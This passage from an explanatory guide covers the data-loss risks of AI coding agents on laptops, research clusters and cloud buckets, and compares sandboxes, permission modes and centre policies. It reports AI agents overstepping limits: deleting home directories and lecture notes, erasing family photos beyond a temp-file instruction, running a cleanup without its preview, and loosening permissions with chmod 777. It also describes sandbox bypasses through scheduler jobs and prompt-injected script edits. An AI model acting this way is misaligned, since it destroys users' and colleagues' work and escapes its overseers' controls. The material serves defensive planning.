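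Sottiaux said the error mostly occurred when users had given Codex full access, with neither a sandbox nor auto-review, a check that rejects high-risk actions. OpenAI called such deletions extremely rare but said they should not happen even in full-access mode. According to a statement quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*, its first measures were to change the instructions the model receives, steer users towards safer permission modes and add safeguards to the harness. A release on 16 July made Codex recognise more forms of forced deletion.

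In August, OpenAI also told Codex not to reuse system variables, strengthened its automatic checks on risky deletions and added safety training, according to Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) adds that deletion commands now verify their target first and that users can no longer switch on full access by accident.

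These fixes should make this particular error rarer, but other commands can also delete a home directory. In December 2025 Claude Code erased most of a user's Mac by running `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/` (Willison, 2025). The last item, `~/`, is shorthand for the home directory. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes a case in which Claude Code had accidentally created a folder named `~`. When it tried to delete that folder, the shell replaced the `~` with the path of the real home directory.

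In August 2026, the developer Sebastien Guillemot had Claude write a script to clean up temporary folders, and the agent tested whether the script would refuse to delete the home directory. The script correctly identified the danger, but the test's own cleanup step used the same variable name for the folder to remove and deleted the home directory. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that Guillemot recovered most of the 700 GB from Git, session logs and other sources.

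Newer models have not ended such reports. In November 2026 a GitHub user running GPT-6 Sol filed one under the title *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, putting the cost at more than $10,000. (Systemd is the software that starts and manages services on most Linux computers.)

### Losing a year of notes to a page-numbering task

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber pages, and it deleted his entire current syllabus and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law. Baude later recovered the files through Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, published on 6 November 2026.

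The possible loss depends on which files the agent can change, and an agent doing a trivial task may be able to change a year's work. Anyone who grants access according to how risky a task sounds would have readily approved this one. It would also be a mistake to reserve backups for ambitious projects.

Dropbox helped because it keeps deleted files and earlier versions on its own servers for a limited time. Synchronisation alone would have made things worse, since the service copies a deletion on one computer to all the others. A command on the user's computer can delete the synchronised files but cannot ordinarily erase the older versions on the server. The options developer's Git history had no such separation from the files it was supposed to protect.

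The earlier version of a file may expire before anyone notices a harmful change. People notice a missing syllabus quickly, but they may not notice a few altered values in a data file until a reviewer asks about them a year later.

### Why command filters and local Git history fall short

Most harnesses compare each shell command with a list of patterns and then allow it, block it or ask the user. Codex had 120 default rules, in 4,700 lines of code, when Zhong and colleagues examined it. They identify two reasons why such filters still miss harmful commands.

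Many commands have the same effect, so a rule against `rm` does not stop an agent from deleting files with `unlink`, the delete option of `find` or a line of Python. A command's effect also depends on the state of the machine. Approving `python3 setup.py` approves whatever that script contains. A command that deletes `$HOME` can be harmless or disastrous depending on the variable's value, which does not appear in the command, and a path into a mirror folder can lead to live data without this being visible in the path. To judge such commands, a filter would have to resolve the variables and links and read the scripts they depend on. It would be easier to check which files each command actually touches.

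Filters are still useful against mistakes. An agent that has made a mistake is not trying to disguise the command, so a rule against recursive deletion of the home directory will catch some accidents. The rule is much weaker when an agent tries to work around a refusal with another command.

Git normally keeps a project's history in a hidden folder called `.git` inside the project. The operating system treats this folder like any other, so any command that can delete the project can delete its history too. Git also restores only what someone has committed, meaning saved to the history. This excludes edits made since the last commit, files outside the project and the large datasets that researchers often tell Git to ignore.

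OpenAI's Codex checks at launch whether a folder is under version control before it recommends settings. This check is useful for bad edits to a script, which Git can reverse in seconds, but it is a poor guide to whether data would survive a deletion. A copy of the repository on another server protects the code if people update it often. Data needs a separate backup where the agent cannot write.

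### Files that run later

An agent can also cause harm by saving a file that some program will run later. Shells run a startup file each time the user opens a terminal. Git can run small programs called hooks before or after events such as a commit. Build tools run scripts that come with a project or with the packages it uses.

Files that an agent edits can cause damage outside its sandbox, because the sandbox restricts only the programs that the agent starts. Suppose an agent may write only inside an analysis folder, and it edits the script that rebuilds the figures. The next day the researcher runs that script from an ordinary terminal, with full permissions. If the agent put a wrong path in a cleanup line, the script can delete files that the agent had no permission to change. An attacker can cause the same kind of damage deliberately, by using a prompt injection to make the agent add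 a line to the script.

Settings files inside a project have already caused problems of this kind. Anthropic received reports of flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In one, a downloaded repository contained a settings file that defined a hook, and Claude Code read the file at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Claude Code now reads such files only after the user has accepted. Techzine describes a similar flaw in Codex, in which a file planted in a project gave the attacker control every time the developer started the program. OpenAI fixed that flaw in August 2025.

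An agent loads memory and instruction files at the start of each session, so a false instruction in one of them will mislead it in every later session until someone removes the instruction.

A record that nobody meant to run can be dangerous too. On 4 August 2026 a Windows user asked Codex to inspect its saved session logs. Vaughan (2026), in *Data as Code*, reconstructs what followed from the user's bug report:

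1. Codex wrote a command for the Bash shell but put the log file's path where Bash expects a program.
2. Bash began to run the log as a script.
3. The log's first record held OpenAI's instructions to the model, including examples of commands it must never run. These examples stood between backticks, and Bash executes text between backticks as a command.
4. One of the examples was a command to delete the home directory, and Bash carried it out.

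No attacker was involved, and a filter for dangerous commands would have found only the path of a log file. This particular accident was very unlikely, but the general hazard is common because agents' logs contain many commands.

A researcher can reduce this risk by making startup files, hooks and settings read-only for the agent, and by running the agent's scripts inside the same sandbox as the agent. Reading changes before running them also helps, especially changes to build scripts, which people tend to skim.

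### Limiting what the agent can reach

The most direct protection is a sandbox that lets the agent write only in its workspace, the folder for the current project. The operating system enforces the limit on each write, so it applies whether the agent uses `rm` or Python, and even if a variable has the wrong value. Vaughan argues that Codex's standard workspace sandbox would have blocked the deletions of home directories. That seems right, as long as the user didn't start the agent in the home directory.

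In the earlier example, the agent's expected loss in the local folder was 0.04 hours a month. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one harmful write in ten lands in the home directory, where the loss is 2,000 hours and people recover half. The expected loss rises to about 2 hours a month, roughly fifty times as much, and 98% of it comes from writes outside the folder, which a sandbox prevents even if the agent is no more careful.

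Sandboxes help only when they are on. Of the six harnesses that Zhong and colleagues compared, Codex and Cursor turned theirs on by default but could offer to rerun a failed command outside it. Claude Code, Gemini and Copilot required users to turn one on, and OpenCode had none. Sandboxes also interfere with legitimate work, such as running tests or using a GPU, so people turn them off. A user who posted *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* on OpenAI's forum had enabled full access because the sandboxed agent could create files only by running Python scripts, and lost 240 GB of files about a day later.

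A well-chosen sandbox can reduce interruptions. Anthropic reports that its sandbox, which allows writes in the workspace and blocks network access by default, cut permission prompts by 84%.

The sandbox's boundary must not depend on anything the agent can choose. An early version of Codex based its sandbox on a folder that the model had supplied, and OpenAI changed it to use the folder where the user had started the session, according to *CVE-2025-59532*, an entry in OSV's database of software flaws. Because paths can contain links, the sandbox also has to work out where a path leads before deciding whether to allow a write. A sandbox that did this and allowed changes only within the mirror would have saved the options developer's live files, but one that allowed changes anywhere in the project would not have stopped the deletion.

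A researcher can also set the boundary by running the agent under a separate user account that can write only to chosen folders. If the account has its own home directory, an agent that deletes HOME by mistake destroys a directory with little in it. Gadget Hacks reports that Codex on Windows runs commands under separate local accounts, and that Windows blocks network access for the default account.

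A virtual machine goes further by giving the agent's programs a simulated computer with its own operating system and files. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, runs code this way. The user chooses which folders to mount, or make available inside the machine, and the code cannot access the rest of the disk apart from Cowork's own settings folder. However, the virtual machine does not protect files in the mounted folders. Docker recounts how Nick Davidov, the founder of a venture capital firm, asked Cowork to organise a desktop and gave it permission to delete only temporary Office files. It deleted a folder with 15 years of family photographs. The virtual machine did not enforce the limit to temporary files, which was only an instruction to the agent.

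The mode of each mount can turn part of such a restriction into a technical limit. Anthropic offers three in Cowork:

- **Read-only** lets the agent read files but not change them. This suits raw data, which an analysis should never alter.
- **Read-write** allows every kind of change, including deletion. It suits a folder of results that the agent can generate again.
- **Read-write without delete** lets the agent create and edit files but not remove them. It suits notes and drafts, at the price of some clutter, because the agent can't clear away its own temporary files.

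The third mode would have protected Baude's notes from deletion, but it still lets an agent empty a file or replace its contents. Among the 290 reports, overwriting and similar writes were slightly more common than deletions. A folder in this mode therefore needs saved earlier versions just as much as one with full write access, and they must be stored where the agent cannot change them.

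## Shared research clusters

A research cluster is a group of computers, called nodes, that a university or national centre runs for many users. Users connect to a login node to edit files and prepare their work. They submit longer computations to a scheduler (usually Slurm), which queues each job and starts it when enough nodes are free. All the nodes share file storage, and each research group has an allocation, a fixed amount of computing time for its members' jobs.

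An agent on a cluster uses the same kind of shell as on a laptop, but its mistakes can harm people who have never used an agent. The agent can delete a colleague's files, slow down storage for everyone, or use up the computing time a whole group was counting on.

Agents already account for much of the activity on some clusters. In *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents*, Zheng, Marthen and colleagues (2026) measured activity on a Harvard cluster from 7 July to 1 August 2026. People running agents made up 19.5% of users but submitted 55.8% of jobs and used 42.7% of GPU time. Agents issued a median of 3.53 commands a minute, compared with 0.17 for people. The researchers attributed a command to an agent only if a known harness on the cluster had started it, so they would have missed agents running on users' laptops. Some of the differences may arise because heavier users are more likely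 to adopt agents.

### Deleting a group's data

Labs usually keep shared data in a project directory that every member can write to. On Linux, permission to delete a file comes from the directory that holds it, not from the file itself, so a colleague's agent can delete a dataset that a researcher has marked read-only. A directory setting called the sticky bit allows only the file's owner or the directory's owner to delete a file, but it also prevents colleagues from clearing away each other's old files.

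Lost files may also be harder to recover on a cluster than on a laptop. Clusters offer scratch space, which is large, fast storage for temporary files. *AI Agents on HPC*, from Aalto University in Finland, says the university does not back up its scratch space. LUMI's *AI agent guide*, written for users of a European supercomputer, warns that none of the machine's file systems is backed up. Without backups, r in the formula for expected loss is zero unless users keep their own copies elsewhere.

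Zheng and colleagues found that the agents of 235 users ran `rm -f`, which deletes files without a confirmation prompt, 23,655 times. That is about 101 times per user, compared with 18 for people working by hand. The counts do not show that agents are more careless per command, because agents issue more commands of most kinds and many of these deletions may have removed the agents' own temporary files.

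More worryingly, VAR had no value in 3.5% of uses of `rm -rf $VAR/`, a command that deletes the directory named by that variable. The shell then runs `rm -rf /`, which means delete everything on the system. The standard Linux version of `rm` blocks that exact command but not `rm -rf $VAR/*`, which targets every top-level directory when VAR is empty. On a cluster, those directories can include the shared project storage.

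### Kyoto University's loss of 77 TB

A similar error destroyed research data at Kyoto University in 2021, with no AI involved. According to the university's *【Supercomputer】Data loss in storage* (2021), a backup program deleted about 34 million files (about 77 TB) between 14 and 16 December. The files belonged to 14 research groups, and the university could not restore those of 4 groups from backup.

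Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which supplied the system, explained the cause in a letter that The Stack translated. The backup script had a command to delete log files more than ten days old. HPE renamed a variable in the script to make it easier to read, then installed the new version while the old one was still running. The shell began reading the new version partway through, when the renamed variable had no value, so the clean-up deleted old research files instead of old logs. HPE took full responsibility.

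Kyoto University's *Notice of Resumption of Backups of the Supercomputer Systems* (2022) shows that the damaged disk held the original files, although The Stack describes it as backup storage. The system regularly copied the files to a second disk and removed from that disk any that were no longer on the first. The university has since replaced the faulty clean-up with a method that deletes nothing, and the second disk now keeps files for about a week after they are deleted from the first. The university also told users that they may need to keep their own copies of important files on another system.

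A researcher's agent has only its user's permissions, so it can usually delete less than Kyoto's script, which could delete the files of 14 groups. In the talk *Hello Computer*, Lentner (2026), a scientist at Purdue University's computing centre, argues that agents make errors happen faster but not on a larger scale. This is a fair point about any single command. But engineers could permanently fix the fault in Kyoto's script, whereas agents keep writing new deletion commands, any of which may contain an empty variable.

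Lentner names confirmation prompts and root-squash as two limits on an agent that tries to delete a project directory. Root-squash stops an administrator of one machine from having administrator powers over the shared storage. It doesn't protect files that the user has permission to delete, so of the two, only the prompt protects those files.

### Loosening permissions

An agent that meets a "permission denied" error may remove the restriction without finding out why it exists. Zheng and colleagues saw agents run `chmod 777`, which lets anyone who can reach a file read, change or run it. The user may not notice, because the agent's script then works and nothing has been lost yet. After that, a mistake by any other user or agent on the cluster could damage the file.

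The change is also awkward to reverse, because the command replaces the old permissions without recording them. If an agent applies it to a whole directory tree, someone has to work out which files were private, which were read-only and which the group could edit. *Using Agentic Coding Assistants*, from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), provides an instruction file for agents that forbids the command.

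### Overloading the file index

Large clusters keep the names, sizes and permissions of files on metadata servers. Listing a directory takes one request, and inspecting its contents usually takes more for each file. An agent that searches a tree of a million files can therefore send millions of requests. NCAR warns that such a "storm" slows the file system for every user. Agents in the Harvard study listed whole directory trees 7.9 times as often per user as people did, and searched inside them 6.7 times as often.

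An agent can cause this harm without write access. A read-only agent would run many of the same searches, so write access adds little to most of this risk. The usual kind of approval doesn't prevent the harm either. *Using Agentic AI on the Cluster*, a guide from the Kempner Institute, an AI institute at Harvard, explains that Claude Code's manual mode runs reading commands such as `grep` without asking. NCAR tells users to have the agent search only inside a specific directory and to a limited depth. Storage systems could limit the rate of index requests, but Zheng and colleagues point out that a limit strict enough to stop a storm of requests might also slow legitimate parallel jobs.

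According to *Agentic Coding Best Practices*, from MIT's computer science laboratory (CSAIL), when an agent keeps retrying a failed connection, a security program blocks its network address, and colleagues who share that address are locked out too. The first block lasts two minutes and each later one lasts twice as long as the one before, so the tenth lasts about 17 hours.

### Spending the allocation

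A retry loop that resubmits a failing GPU job can use up an allocation within hours, according to *Best Practices & Limitations* from Purdue's computing centre, RCAC. Failures late in a job waste the most GPU time. In an invented example, a group has 5,000 GPU-hours left, and each job uses 8 GPUs and crashes after two hours, when it tries to save its results. An agent that submits 20 variants at a time uses 320 GPU-hours a round. If it starts on Friday evening and no job has to wait in the queue, the allocation will be gone by Sunday morning.

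Agents seem less likely than people to repeat a simple mistake. When a job ran out of memory, agents in the Harvard study resubmitted it with the same memory request 3% of the time, compared with 40% for people. But an agent can forget what it learned when a session ends. Among agent users who had failed jobs, 57% saw the same failure recur on a separate occasion, typically about nine hours later. The study gives no comparable figure for people.

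Unlike the loss from a deletion, this loss has a known upper limit, since the agent cannot use more time than the group has left. A group can lower the limit by asking its centre for a separate budget for the agent's jobs. With a budget of 500 GPU-hours, the agent in the example would run out in about three hours, and the group would keep 90% of its time. A time limit on each job also helps, but it does not stop the agent from submitting more jobs.

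### What the centres allow

Computing centres generally hold the account holder responsible for what an agent does. CHTC, a computing centre at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, tells users that "The agent did it" is no excuse. This gives users a reason to be careful, but it doesn't undo damage such as the loss of a colleague's files. The centres disagree about which precautions to require.

The University of Arizona's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows* prohibits unattended agents. NERSC, a US Department of Energy supercomputing centre in California, instead recommends limiting where agents can write. USC CARC's *AI Coding Agents* describes the University of Southern California's own controls, which it installs on agents.

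| Centre | Working without approval | Files the agent may change | Main means of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Arizona | Prohibited | No unsupervised deletions or permission changes | Staff can stop agents and their jobs |
| NCAR | No automatic approval of commands | One project directory | Users follow the guidance |
| Purdue RCAC | More freedom for research, none for operations | Preferably scratch space | Users configure their harness |
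| LUMI | Users should monitor the agent actively | Those the container exposes | Users run the agent in a container |
| NERSC | Routine work inside a workspace | A working directory in home or scratch space | The harness's sandbox |
| USC CARC | Job submissions and some other actions need approval | Other groups' directories protected from destructive commands | Central rules and a live check |
| Kempner Institute | Allowed in batch jobs with limits | Those the user's rules allow | Permission rules and job time limits |

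None of these rules comes with figures on how many files or computing hours it has saved, so the choice between them depends mostly on how each one works.

### Prohibiting unattended work

Arizona's ban covers any workflow in which an agent acts repeatedly, without a person approving each action, until it reaches a goal. One of its examples is an agent that resubmits jobs based on earlier results. Researchers may still let an agent run commands they have reviewed. Safeguards written only into a prompt do not count as human oversight. The university justifies the ban by saying that agents can behave unpredictably and get around safeguards, and that staff may struggle to reconstruct what an agent did.

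The ban reduces the risk of overnight retry loops, which a file sandbox would not stop, but it also rules out useful overnight work. In the Harvard study, agents took a median of 16 minutes to inspect a job, edit something and submit the next one. At that pace, an agent could complete about 50 rounds between 6 p.m. and 8 a.m., but an Arizona researcher would have to stay up to approve them.

Fred Hutch, a cancer research centre in Seattle, is stricter still. It bans AI tools that send data from the cluster to outside servers, and wants researchers to use AI to write workflow files, not to submit or manage jobs. This takes more time, but a person reviews the workflow before it uses shared resources, and the researcher gets a file that others can rerun.

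Shared clusters can partly enforce a ban on agents. MIT CSAIL runs a script that finds and kills agents on its Slurm login nodes, although Zheng and colleagues argue that a ban would be hard to enforce because agents use the same shell and scheduler as people. An agent running on a laptop is harder to catch. NERSC's *Getting started with Claude Code on Perlmutter* warns that an agent connecting from outside through its own remote commands appears to the system as the user and escapes the centre's safeguards.

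### Approving each command

NCAR wants a person to review shell commands and job scripts before they run. This could catch a recursive deletion or an oversized job, if the reviewer understands the command. But at the median rate in the Harvard study, an agent issues about 210 commands an hour. If a third of them needed approval, the researcher would have to answer a prompt every 51 seconds, and people who see that many prompts tend to stop reading them.

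Purdue RCAC reduces the number of prompts by separating research from operations. Research includes writing analysis code and drafting job scripts, where mistakes usually do little harm and appear quickly. Operations include deleting or moving data, cancelling jobs and changing permissions, where the user should review every command. The division is sensible, but a single script can belong to both categories. For example, an analysis program that clears its output folder before each run can delete the wrong data if the folder's path is wrong.

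### Setting technical boundaries

NERSC recommends a workspace sandbox (workspace-write mode), with shared project data kept outside the workspace. The agent can still read that data, so the researcher copies only the files that need changing into the workspace, then checks the results before copying them back. Copying takes some storage and effort, but the sandbox avoids many approval prompts, as it does on a laptop. NERSC's guide to Claude Code is more cautious and recommends manual approval as well as the sandbox.

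The boundary that confines an agent has to work on the cluster where the agent runs. Purdue RCAC says that the sandboxes built into harnesses are often unavailable on shared login nodes. Containers, which package a program with its own view of the file system, can also offer less isolation than they appear to. Purdue's container software, Apptainer, automatically gives the container write access to the user's real home directory, scratch space and, on some clusters, project storage, so an agent that runs `rm -rf` in any of these deletes the real files.

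LUMI nevertheless recommends containers, and the two centres' advice is compatible. Like Cowork's virtual machine, a container protects only the files it leaves out or mounts as read-only. On a system like Purdue's, a researcher has to switch off the automatic mounts and add back only the directories the agent needs. Aalto University advises users to test what their settings block. One safe test is to put a worthless file outside the project and ask the agent to delete it.

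An agent can bypass its sandbox by submitting a job, because the scheduler runs the job on another node, outside the sandbox and with the user's normal permissions. A script that the agent writes and the user runs later can bypass it in a similar way. A person needs to review the job scripts, or the jobs need their own sandbox.

USC CARC shows users each Slurm script before submission. Its controls have three layers: a file of cluster rules for the model to read, fixed permission rules that only administrators can change, and a program that checks each shell or file action before it happens. The program can block a destructive command aimed at another group's directory even where the file permissions would allow it, and it keeps heavy computation off the login nodes. These controls cause researchers little inconvenience beyond some prompts and the occasional wrongly blocked command.

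The USC team tested the check on hundreds of simulated tool calls, then tried the agents in more than sixty real scenarios on the cluster. These tests are good evidence that the check handles the cases its designers anticipated. However, the team adjusted the rules in response to the real scenarios, so those results are weaker evidence that the check handles commands the team did not anticipate. USC also admits that users can avoid the central settings by installing their own copy of Codex. Purdue withdrew its own central settings for a similar reason. Purdue RCAC's *Harness Settings (Retired)* says that they did not reliably control agents that users had installed themselves.

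For file changes, technical boundaries seem the best of the three approaches where a centre can make them work, because they still hold when the user is tired or asleep. They need to be combined with approval of job scripts and a cap on computing time. A centre that can provide none of this has a reasonable case for Arizona's ban. Backups make any of these rules safer. In *HPC meets agentic AI tools, any advice / thoughts?*, a post to a mailing list for cluster specialists, Sayed (2026) describes keeping a copy of all critical and clinical data where no agent can reach it, while letting agents work freely on the non-critical data.

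## Shared cloud storage

Research groups that share large datasets often keep them in a bucket, a cloud company's storage container that people and programs can access over a network. Amazon S3 and Google Cloud Storage are two widely used services. A bucket holds objects, which are files stored under names such as `reference/stations.csv`. The `reference/` part is a prefix, meaning the beginning of the name, although it looks like a folder.

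A program that reads `reference/stations.csv` from a shared bucket gets whatever the bucket holds under that name at that moment, so an agent's upload affects every later reader. People who share code through Git each have a working copy instead, and receive a colleague's changes only when they pull them. An agent's changes to a project directory on a cluster also reach every later reader, but a bucket may have readers at other institutions too.

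### How a wrong file spreads

Suppose `reference/stations.csv` lists weather station heights in metres, and four researchers' pipelines read it every night. An agent tidying the data converts the heights to feet and saves the file under the same name.

If an agent overwrites a table in Amazon S3 with wrong data, four pipelines that read the table every night will still finish normally. Amazon Web Services' *How S3 Versioning works* explains that S3 returns the newest version of an object by default. If nobody notices for six weeks, the pipelines will produce 168 sets of wrong results. If the agent had deleted the table instead, S3 would have returned a "not found" error and the pipelines would have stopped that night. Someone would have looked for the file the next morning.

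Restoring the table takes a minute, but somebody then has to find and rerun the 168 sets and everything people have calculated from them. In the formula for expected loss, r can therefore be close to 1 for the file but much lower for the loss as a whole.

Deletions can also go unnoticed, because a pipeline that processes every file under a prefix will skip a missing one, and its averages will shift without an error message. Pipelines can guard against both missing and overwritten files by checking that every file on a fixed list is present and fetching each one by its version ID, a label that S3 gives to each stored version. They then get the same contents until a person chooses a newer version.

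### What each permission lets an agent destroy

S3 has separate permissions for different kinds of change, which AWS's *Required permissions for Amazon S3 API operations* lists. These matter most for an agent:

| Permission | What the agent can do | What it can destroy |
|---|---|---|
| `PutObject` | Create and overwrite files | The contents of any file the permission covers, if the bucket keeps no old versions |
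| `DeleteObject` | Delete files without naming a version | The same files, again if the bucket keeps no old versions |
| `DeleteObjectVersion` | Permanently delete a particular version | The old copies needed for recovery |
| `PutLifecycleConfiguration` | Set rules for automatic deletion | Any file in the bucket, including old versions, after a delay |
| `PutBucketVersioning` | Stop the bucket from keeping new versions | Nothing immediately, but later overwrites may be permanent |
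| `PutObjectRetention` | Lock a version or extend its lock | Nothing, but it can make unwanted files impossible to delete |
| `BypassGovernanceRetention` | Override the weaker kind of lock | Locked versions, if the agent can also delete versions |
| `PutBucketPolicy` | Change who may do what | Potentially everything, because the agent can give itself other permissions |

An agent with permission to set lifecycle rules can empty an S3 bucket without any permission to delete, because S3 itself does the deleting. A new lifecycle configuration also replaces the existing one, so an agent that adds a rule for its temporary files can accidentally remove the group's other rules. Rules match prefixes as plain text, so a rule for `results/run-4` also covers `results/run-42`.

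Groups often grant more than one of these permissions at once. AWS offers a sample policy for read and write access that lets a program get, put and delete every object in a bucket. An agent with these permissions could destroy all the data in the bucket unless versioning is on, in which case it could hide or replace every object but not erase the old versions.

### Creating files without overwriting them

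AWS's *How to prevent object overwrites with conditional writes* explains that S3 uses the same `PutObject` permission for creating and overwriting files, and that uploading a file under an existing name replaces the old one in a bucket without versioning. An agent that should only add results can therefore overwrite earlier ones by reusing a name.

A conditional write prevents this. The program adds the `If-None-Match` header to its upload, and S3 rejects the upload if the name is already in use. An agent might omit the header, but the bucket's owner can require it. S3 added this option in November 2024, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 now supports enforcement of conditional write operations* (2024).

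AWS's *Enforce conditional writes on Amazon S3 buckets* gives a policy that allows one user to upload only under unused names. The group has to watch for three problems when it applies such a policy to an agent:

- **Other grants.** Permissions add up, so the policy has no effect if another policy already gives the agent unrestricted uploads. A rule that denies uploads without the condition is safer.
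- **Deletion.** S3 treats the name of a deleted file as unused. An agent that can delete can therefore remove a file and upload a replacement, so a create-only grant has to exclude deletion.
- **Copying.** S3's copy command does not work where the policy applies, which will break some tools. The agent has to upload its files instead.

Some files, such as a shared list of samples, need regular updates. For these, the owner can instead require that S3 accept an upload only if the file has not changed since the agent read it. This prevents the agent from overwriting an edit that a colleague made in the meantime. It would not have protected the table of station heights, because that agent was working from the current version. AWS's *Amazon S3 now supports conditional deletes in S3 general purpose buckets* (2025) describes the same check for deletions.

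### Recovering a file in S3

Versioning is off by default, according to AWS's *Retaining multiple versions of objects with S3 Versioning*. Once someone turns it on, an overwrite adds a new version and keeps the old one, which a person can retrieve by its ID and upload again. An ordinary deletion works differently:

1. S3 keeps every version of the file and places a delete marker on top.
2. The marker becomes the current version, so programs that ask for the file get an error.
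3. A person turns on "Show versions" in the S3 website and finds the marker with the file's old versions.
4. The person deletes the marker, and the most recent of the old versions becomes current again.

The last step requires permission to delete versions, because the marker is itself a version. An agent with that permission could repair its own deletions but could also permanently erase the old copies, so it is better to leave such repairs to a person.

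Routine cleanup can also delete old versions. AWS's *Troubleshooting versioning* recommends a rule that removes them after a set period, and gives 30 days as an example. That rule would have deleted the correct station heights before anyone noticed the mistake six weeks later. A group can usually keep old versions of reference files much longer, since files that rarely change accumulate few versions.

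For extra protection, the owner can turn on a setting that demands a second form of authentication before anyone deletes a version or changes the versioning setting. Object Lock is stronger still. It prevents anyone from deleting a version until a chosen date, and AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two modes:

- **Governance mode** blocks most users, but anyone with the bypass permission can override it. The S3 website sends the override automatically, so a person with that permission may delete a locked version without realising it was locked.
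- **Compliance mode** blocks everyone, including the account's main administrator. Nobody can shorten the lock, and the only way to delete the version early is to delete the whole AWS account.

Neither mode stops an agent from adding a newer version or a delete marker on top of the locked version. A pipeline that asks for the latest version will still read the wrong heights, even though the locked version preserves the right ones.

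### How Google's soft delete differs

Google Cloud Storage's soft delete feature keeps files for a set time after someone deletes or overwrites them. It is on by default for seven days, and the owner can choose up to 90. Terra, a biomedical research platform, has the same default for buckets in new workspaces.

Nobody can purge soft-deleted files in Google Cloud Storage before the retention period ends, whatever permissions they have. An agent that can change a bucket's settings can switch soft delete off, but this affects only later deletions. In Amazon S3, by contrast, someone with the right permissions can erase old versions immediately unless Object Lock protects them. Google's soft delete also covers the deletion of a whole bucket, but not of the Google Cloud project that contains it, so Google recommends blocking project deletion or keeping important backups in another project.

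A group on Google Cloud still needs versioning for its shared reference files, because an incorrect table might go unnoticed for six weeks. The seven-day recovery window is only long enough for problems that are noticed quickly, such as a deletion that stops the next night's pipelines.

### Three grants for the same agent

In this invented example, eight researchers share an S3 bucket with 20 TB of data. Once a week, they copy the data to a university server that the agent cannot reach. The agent reads the raw data, computes for 12 hours and saves its results under `results/run-042/`. All three access grants let the agent read its inputs, so they differ only in what they let it change.

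| Grant | Worst outcome | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Full access to the bucket | The agent erases every file and every old version | About 44 hours to copy the data back at 1 gigabit per second, plus up to a week of everyone's work |
| Write and delete access to `results/run-042/`, without versioning | The agent destroys the run's results, or replaces them after colleagues have started using them | 12 hours to rerun the analysis, plus the time to redo colleagues' work |
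| Create-only access to `results/run-042/`, with versioning | The agent adds wrong or useless files that colleagues mistake for good ones | Minutes to remove the files, plus the time to redo any work based on them |

Full access could also lead to a problem like the one with the station heights, which might take longer to fix than a mass deletion. If the group had no weekly copy, though, a mass deletion could destroy raw data that nobody can collect again.

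Restricting the agent to one prefix provides most of the benefit. It reduces the possible damage from eight people's data to one run, and requires only one line in a policy. Create-only access adds the most when colleagues read the results while the agent is still working, because files they have already used cannot change. It is less convenient, since the agent needs a new name for each attempt and can't delete files from failed ones.

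Versioning adds little protection against the agent under the third grant, because the agent cannot overwrite or delete anything if the policy works. It mainly helps if the policy has a gap or a person makes a mistake in the same prefix. Versioning is much more useful under the second grant, where the group could restore anything the agent overwrote or deleted, provided the agent could not delete versions.

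Even with create-only access, an agent can save wrong results. But a person could also save the same results if a read-only agent proposed them, so write access adds little to this risk.

### Using write permission for extortion

In January 2025, the security company Halcyon reported in *Abusing AWS Native Services* that a criminal it called Codefinger had used exposed AWS keys that could read and write files in S3. The attacker replaced the files with encrypted versions and demanded payment for the encryption key, which Amazon does not store. Halcyon knew of two victims.

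AWS's *Preventing unintended encryption of Amazon S3 objects* confirms that the attackers used valid credentials and did not exploit a flaw in S3. This makes the attacks hard to tell apart from legitimate work, although Amazon says its automatic defences have stopped a high percentage of attempts. Amazon's first recommendation is to use short-lived credentials.

An agent that can overwrite files could hold them to ransom even without permission to delete them. The attacker made the files unreadable just by overwriting them. The attacker also set them to be deleted within seven days, which requires the separate lifecycle permission, but this only added pressure to pay.

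Versioning would have kept the unencrypted files, as long as the stolen key did not permit deleting versions or setting lifecycle rules. A key that only permitted creating new files would have prevented the attackers from replacing any existing ones. Neither Halcyon nor Amazon mentions an AI agent in these attacks, but an agent's key would be just as useful to a criminal, and a prompt injection might cause the agent to reveal it.

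Amazon has since made the method harder to use. AWS's *Default SSE-C setting for new buckets FAQ* says that new buckets in nearly all regions have had this kind of encryption switched off since April 2026. Amazon also switched it off in existing buckets, except in accounts that already held files encrypted this way. But anyone who can read and overwrite a file can still replace it with a version that only they can decrypt.

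### Bucket losses caused by AI agents

There seems to be no well-documented case of an AI agent destroying a shared bucket. The closest is a developer's Reddit post, which dev.ua retells in *Now I have no idea how to explain this to my boss*.

A developer had a script that compared an S3 bucket with a database and deleted files that the database did not list. The developer always ran it in preview mode first. The developer then asked Codex to remove duplicate files before the clean-up continued. Codex wrote and ran a script for the duplicates, then immediately ran the clean-up script without the preview. The clean-up script used a local test database but the credentials for the live bucket, which the developer had stored on the same computer. It presumably found few of the live files in the test database and treated the rest as unwanted. By the time the developer stopped it, only 34 KB of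 the users' 3 TB of data remained.

The developer recovered because another server happened to have a copy of the whole bucket, made three days earlier. That server was supposed to make regular backups, but the developer had never finished setting them up. A read-only credential for the bucket would have been enough for the preview, and would have made the real run fail.

Fortune (2026) reports that the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website when the agent erased the live system, including a database with years of course data. A setup mistake on a new laptop had caused the automation to misidentify which resources were real and which were safe to delete. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS support.

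In both cases, something on the developer's computer misrepresented what was in the cloud. The same could easily happen in research, where people often test a script on a small sample before running it on the full data. Few groups have a reason to publish a bucket loss, so the lack of better-documented cases is only weak evidence that such losses are rare.

### Runaway storage and transfer costs

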